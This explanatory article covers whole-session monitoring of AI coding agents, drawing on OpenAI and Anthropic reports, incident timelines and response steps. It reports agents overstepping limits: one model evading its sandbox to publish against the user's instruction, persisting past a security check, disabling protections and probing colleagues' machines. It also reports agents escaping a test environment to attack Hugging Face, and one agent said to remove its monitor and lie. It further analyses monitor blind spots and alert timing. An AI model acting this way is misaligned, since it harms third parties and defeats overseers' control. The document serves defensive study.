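Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a company's public help pages and adds that staff phone numbers must stay private. The agent opens the staff directory to check the spelling of names and copies the entries it needs, including phone numbers, into a notes file. It then builds the new pages from that file and publishes them. Each step is a normal part of the job, but together the four steps make the phone numbers public. A reviewer who looked only at the last step would see an action the developer had asked for.

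Limits on totals cause a similar problem. If the developer lets the agent spend up to $50 on test services and it makes repeated $8 purchases, the seventh exceeds the limit but looks the same as the first.

Auto mode and Auto-review each see some of the session's history but judge only one proposed action at a time. In auto mode, the agent could read the directory and write the notes file without any review. Whole-session monitoring, which OpenAI calls trajectory-level monitoring, judges a sequence of actions together.

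### What a whole-session monitor needs

A monitor needs a complete record of the session, including tool results and the work of subagents. In the help-page example, a list of commands alone would show that the agent read the directory, but not that phone numbers ended up in the notes. The record also has to survive compaction, since a summary may leave out a step that mattered. It should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

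The monitor also needs the user's limits as the user worded them. Without the instruction about phone numbers, it might treat publishing a staff list as what the developer wanted.

Judging what the actions are leading to is harder. Compromised sessions are probably rare, so even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms. If one session in 1,000 is compromised, and the monitor catches it but also flags 1% of the uncompromised ones, only about one alert in 11 is real.

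A monitor that can pause the session is much more useful than one that can only send a message. If it raises an alarm at 2 a.m., pausing the agent prevents further damage while the developer sleeps. If the alarm is false, the pause delays the work by a few hours, which is usually recoverable.

### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI built a monitor of this kind after one of its models misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one that can work alone for very long periods.

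In one case, a model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions of the public project it was working on told participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions and spent about an hour getting past the sandbox to do so. Ordinary text in the project had overridden the user's limit, which is what a prompt injection aims for, although nobody had planted this text. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but that didn't undo the mistake, because other participants had already seen the method and several later record-setting entries built on it.

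In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and kept trying after a security check blocked its first attempt. OpenAI says each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made several changes before restoring limited access:

- it turned the failures it had seen into new tests;
- it trained the model to take fewer actions without permission;
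- it added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false;
- it gave users a better view of long sessions, including the actions taken and the monitor's interventions.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and says that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer. It gives no figures and doesn't say how much of the forgetting came from compaction. The finding suggests that an agent may be most likely to forget a limit such as "don't publish anything yet" late in a session, when it is most likely to have something to publish. A monitor that keeps the original wording could still catch the violation.

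OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't report the counts and the model didn't always repeat the behaviour in a replay.

The severity ratings also might not hold if an attacker were involved. In one of the missed cases, the model started a second Codex session with the protections off, although it had no need to. In another, it explored its user's other machines and tried to enter some belonging to colleagues, without a good reason. If an outsider had been directing the session, both could have been important steps in an attack.

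When this monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue it, so the monitor still depends partly on human approval. Users may take rare pauses more seriously than frequent permission prompts, but OpenAI hasn't published a test of that.

### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

On 29 October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a larger internal monitoring system. The system covers all internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

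An AI reviewer checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for internal Codex use, this review runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its history. OpenAI is moving toward a review at least every 30 minutes.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the rest of the session's history and reconstructs what happened. It can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Diario TI describes a further automated step for sensitive work, which compares the session's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. The most urgent alerts go to OpenAI's security and training teams.

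These stages reduce the false-alarm problem, because only flagged sessions get the compute-heavy investigation. Monitoring still takes a lot of computing power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That figure includes monitoring of training and evaluations, so it may not match the figure for coding agents alone.

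Unlike auto mode's classifier, OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's own explanations for signs of intent. This would have helped in the case of the private solutions, because the model openly stated that it was working around a security check. But if a hijacked agent mistakes the attacker's instruction for its user's, its reasoning could look like that of an agent doing an ordinary task.

### From twelve days to fifteen minutes

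Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how much detection times can vary. In both, the agents acted on their own, and no outsider had hijacked them.

In July, OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without knowing that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, 12 days after the main attack began, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

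OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not know about the message board. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but that the run continued. A warning shortens time to detection only if it reaches someone able to respond.

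Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for this kind of misbehaviour were not active in those tests. On 20 July, the day it made the connection, OpenAI also published its account of the long-running model and reported no serious circumvention since restoring access. That statement covered only that model's internal use. A company can truthfully report that its monitors have found nothing serious while agents they don't cover are doing damage.

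Monitoring and response went much better in the September incident, when a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still in progress.

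OpenAI also replayed the recorded July attack through its new monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself on an incident it already understood, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. An outsider who hijacked an agent would also have a strong reason to make its activity look routine.

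### How much can happen before the alert

A check at the end of each turn usually comes quickly because most turns are short, but long turns delay it. If an agent were compromised at a random moment in a 94-minute turn without compaction, the first check would come 47 minutes later on average. Checking every 30 minutes would cut that delay to about 15 minutes.

Over the eight-hour day in the earlier example, checking every 30 minutes would reduce the attacker's expected time in control from about 23 minutes to about 1.4, if every check caught the compromise. But the benefit depends on how fast the attacker works. In the second-hand report of an agent in Cursor, the theft took less than two minutes. If a theft like that began at a random moment, a check would occur during it only about one time in 15. According to Willison's timeline, the agents in the Hugging Face attack took almost 13 hours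 to gain administrator control of several groups of servers, long enough for about 25 checks.

An alert also has to lead to a decision that takes effect. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also halts if the system itself fails. The system covers OpenAI's research workloads, so the 35-second limit may not apply to an employee's ordinary Codex session.

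Based on the September times, an attacker would have about 18 minutes before a person started to look, which is enough time to steal every key on a laptop. Whole-session monitoring therefore can't replace limits on what an agent can access or review of irreversible actions.

### Agents that stop to ask

When an agent stops to ask its user a question, Anthropic counts this as an important kind of oversight, and it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns from its February study, Claude sorted the common reasons for stopping:

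| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these questions are about getting the work right. They give the user a chance to notice an attack, but the listed reasons don't include Claude finding something suspicious. Requests for credentials could help an attacker, since a user who answers them regularly might give a compromised agent the password it asks for. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

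A more persistent model may stop less often. OpenAI says its long-running model often kept trying when it hit a sandbox limit, whereas its previous models would return to the user. With those earlier models, every blocked action therefore gave the user a chance to review what the agent was doing.

Anthropic mainly concluded from the February study that effective oversight will require new ways to monitor agents after release. OpenAI reached a similar view because internal use of its paused model had revealed behaviour that its tests missed. But the model's developer can't always do this monitoring. Anthropic can't reliably link requests to its public API into sessions, so a company that builds its own agent on Claude can better keep the full record and monitor it.

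### What outsiders have tested

Most of the evidence for whole-session monitoring comes from the companies that run it. In an outside test, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They focused on how much of the agents' activity the monitors covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert them. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July, but did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was already making.

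The published measurements are the detection times in the September incident and the July replay, the 20% running cost, and Anthropic's counts of why Claude stops. Those counts don't show whether a stop ever prevented harm. OpenAI's claims about better memory for instructions and about the monitor for the long-running model are supported only by its own descriptions, which include no numbers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent results for Control Room and no count of false alerts that led to a shutdown.

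None of these results includes a miss rate for sessions hijacked by an outsider, which a company would need to decide how much to rely on such a monitor.

### What to do after finding a compromise

Official advice on responding is still new. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which advanced agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that the practices apply to training and evaluation, so they don't directly cover a developer whose coding agent has been hijacked. The steps below are inferences from the attacks described earlier and have not been tested.

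1. Stop the session, its subagents and any scheduled runs that share its settings. Then disconnect the machine or container from the network, because programs the agent started may keep running. Even in Control Room, CIOL notes, the underlying process can continue after the model's output stops.

2. Revoke every credential the session could reach, including ones it doesn't seem to have used. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), in a checklist for an unrelated malicious package, lists saved browser passwords, login tokens and the keys for reaching other machines. Create the replacements on a clean computer, or the attacker may steal those too.

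3. Preserve the logs before deleting anything. The agent's own record shows what it read and did, while network logs and the code-hosting service's records can show what the agent's record leaves out. A disposable container needs to send its logs elsewhere as it runs, because deleting it destroys the evidence along with the attacker's files.

4. Inspect whatever carries over to the next session, including instruction files, memory, plugins, hooks, tool connections and the computer's start-up files. Don't open the affected agent to help with the search, since starting it may run the attacker's command again.

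5. Review every change since the compromise began, including accepted pull requests and published packages. If nobody can establish when it began, start from the last version that the team has good reason to trust. Discarding a night's work may be safer than searching thousands of lines for a few malicious ones.

6. Rebuild the environment from a clean copy made before the compromise. Copying the old settings folder into the new environment could bring the attacker back.

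Responders revoke credentials early because stolen keys keep working after the agent has stopped. If two people are available, one can save the logs while the other revokes the keys.

Revoking access is also easier when the agent has its own accounts. OpenAI includes agent identity among the measures it uses to run persistent agents. If an agent uses a developer's personal login, revoking it also locks out the developer, and the logs may not show which of them took an action.

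A team also has to decide when to restart its agents. After a shared service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker, CyberScoop reports. It resumed evaluations on 7 July, when the leaders in charge still didn't know about the message board its agents had been using. The main attack on Hugging Face began the next day. OpenAI has since planned to centralise its incident response, which its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists alongside better monitoring and alerting.
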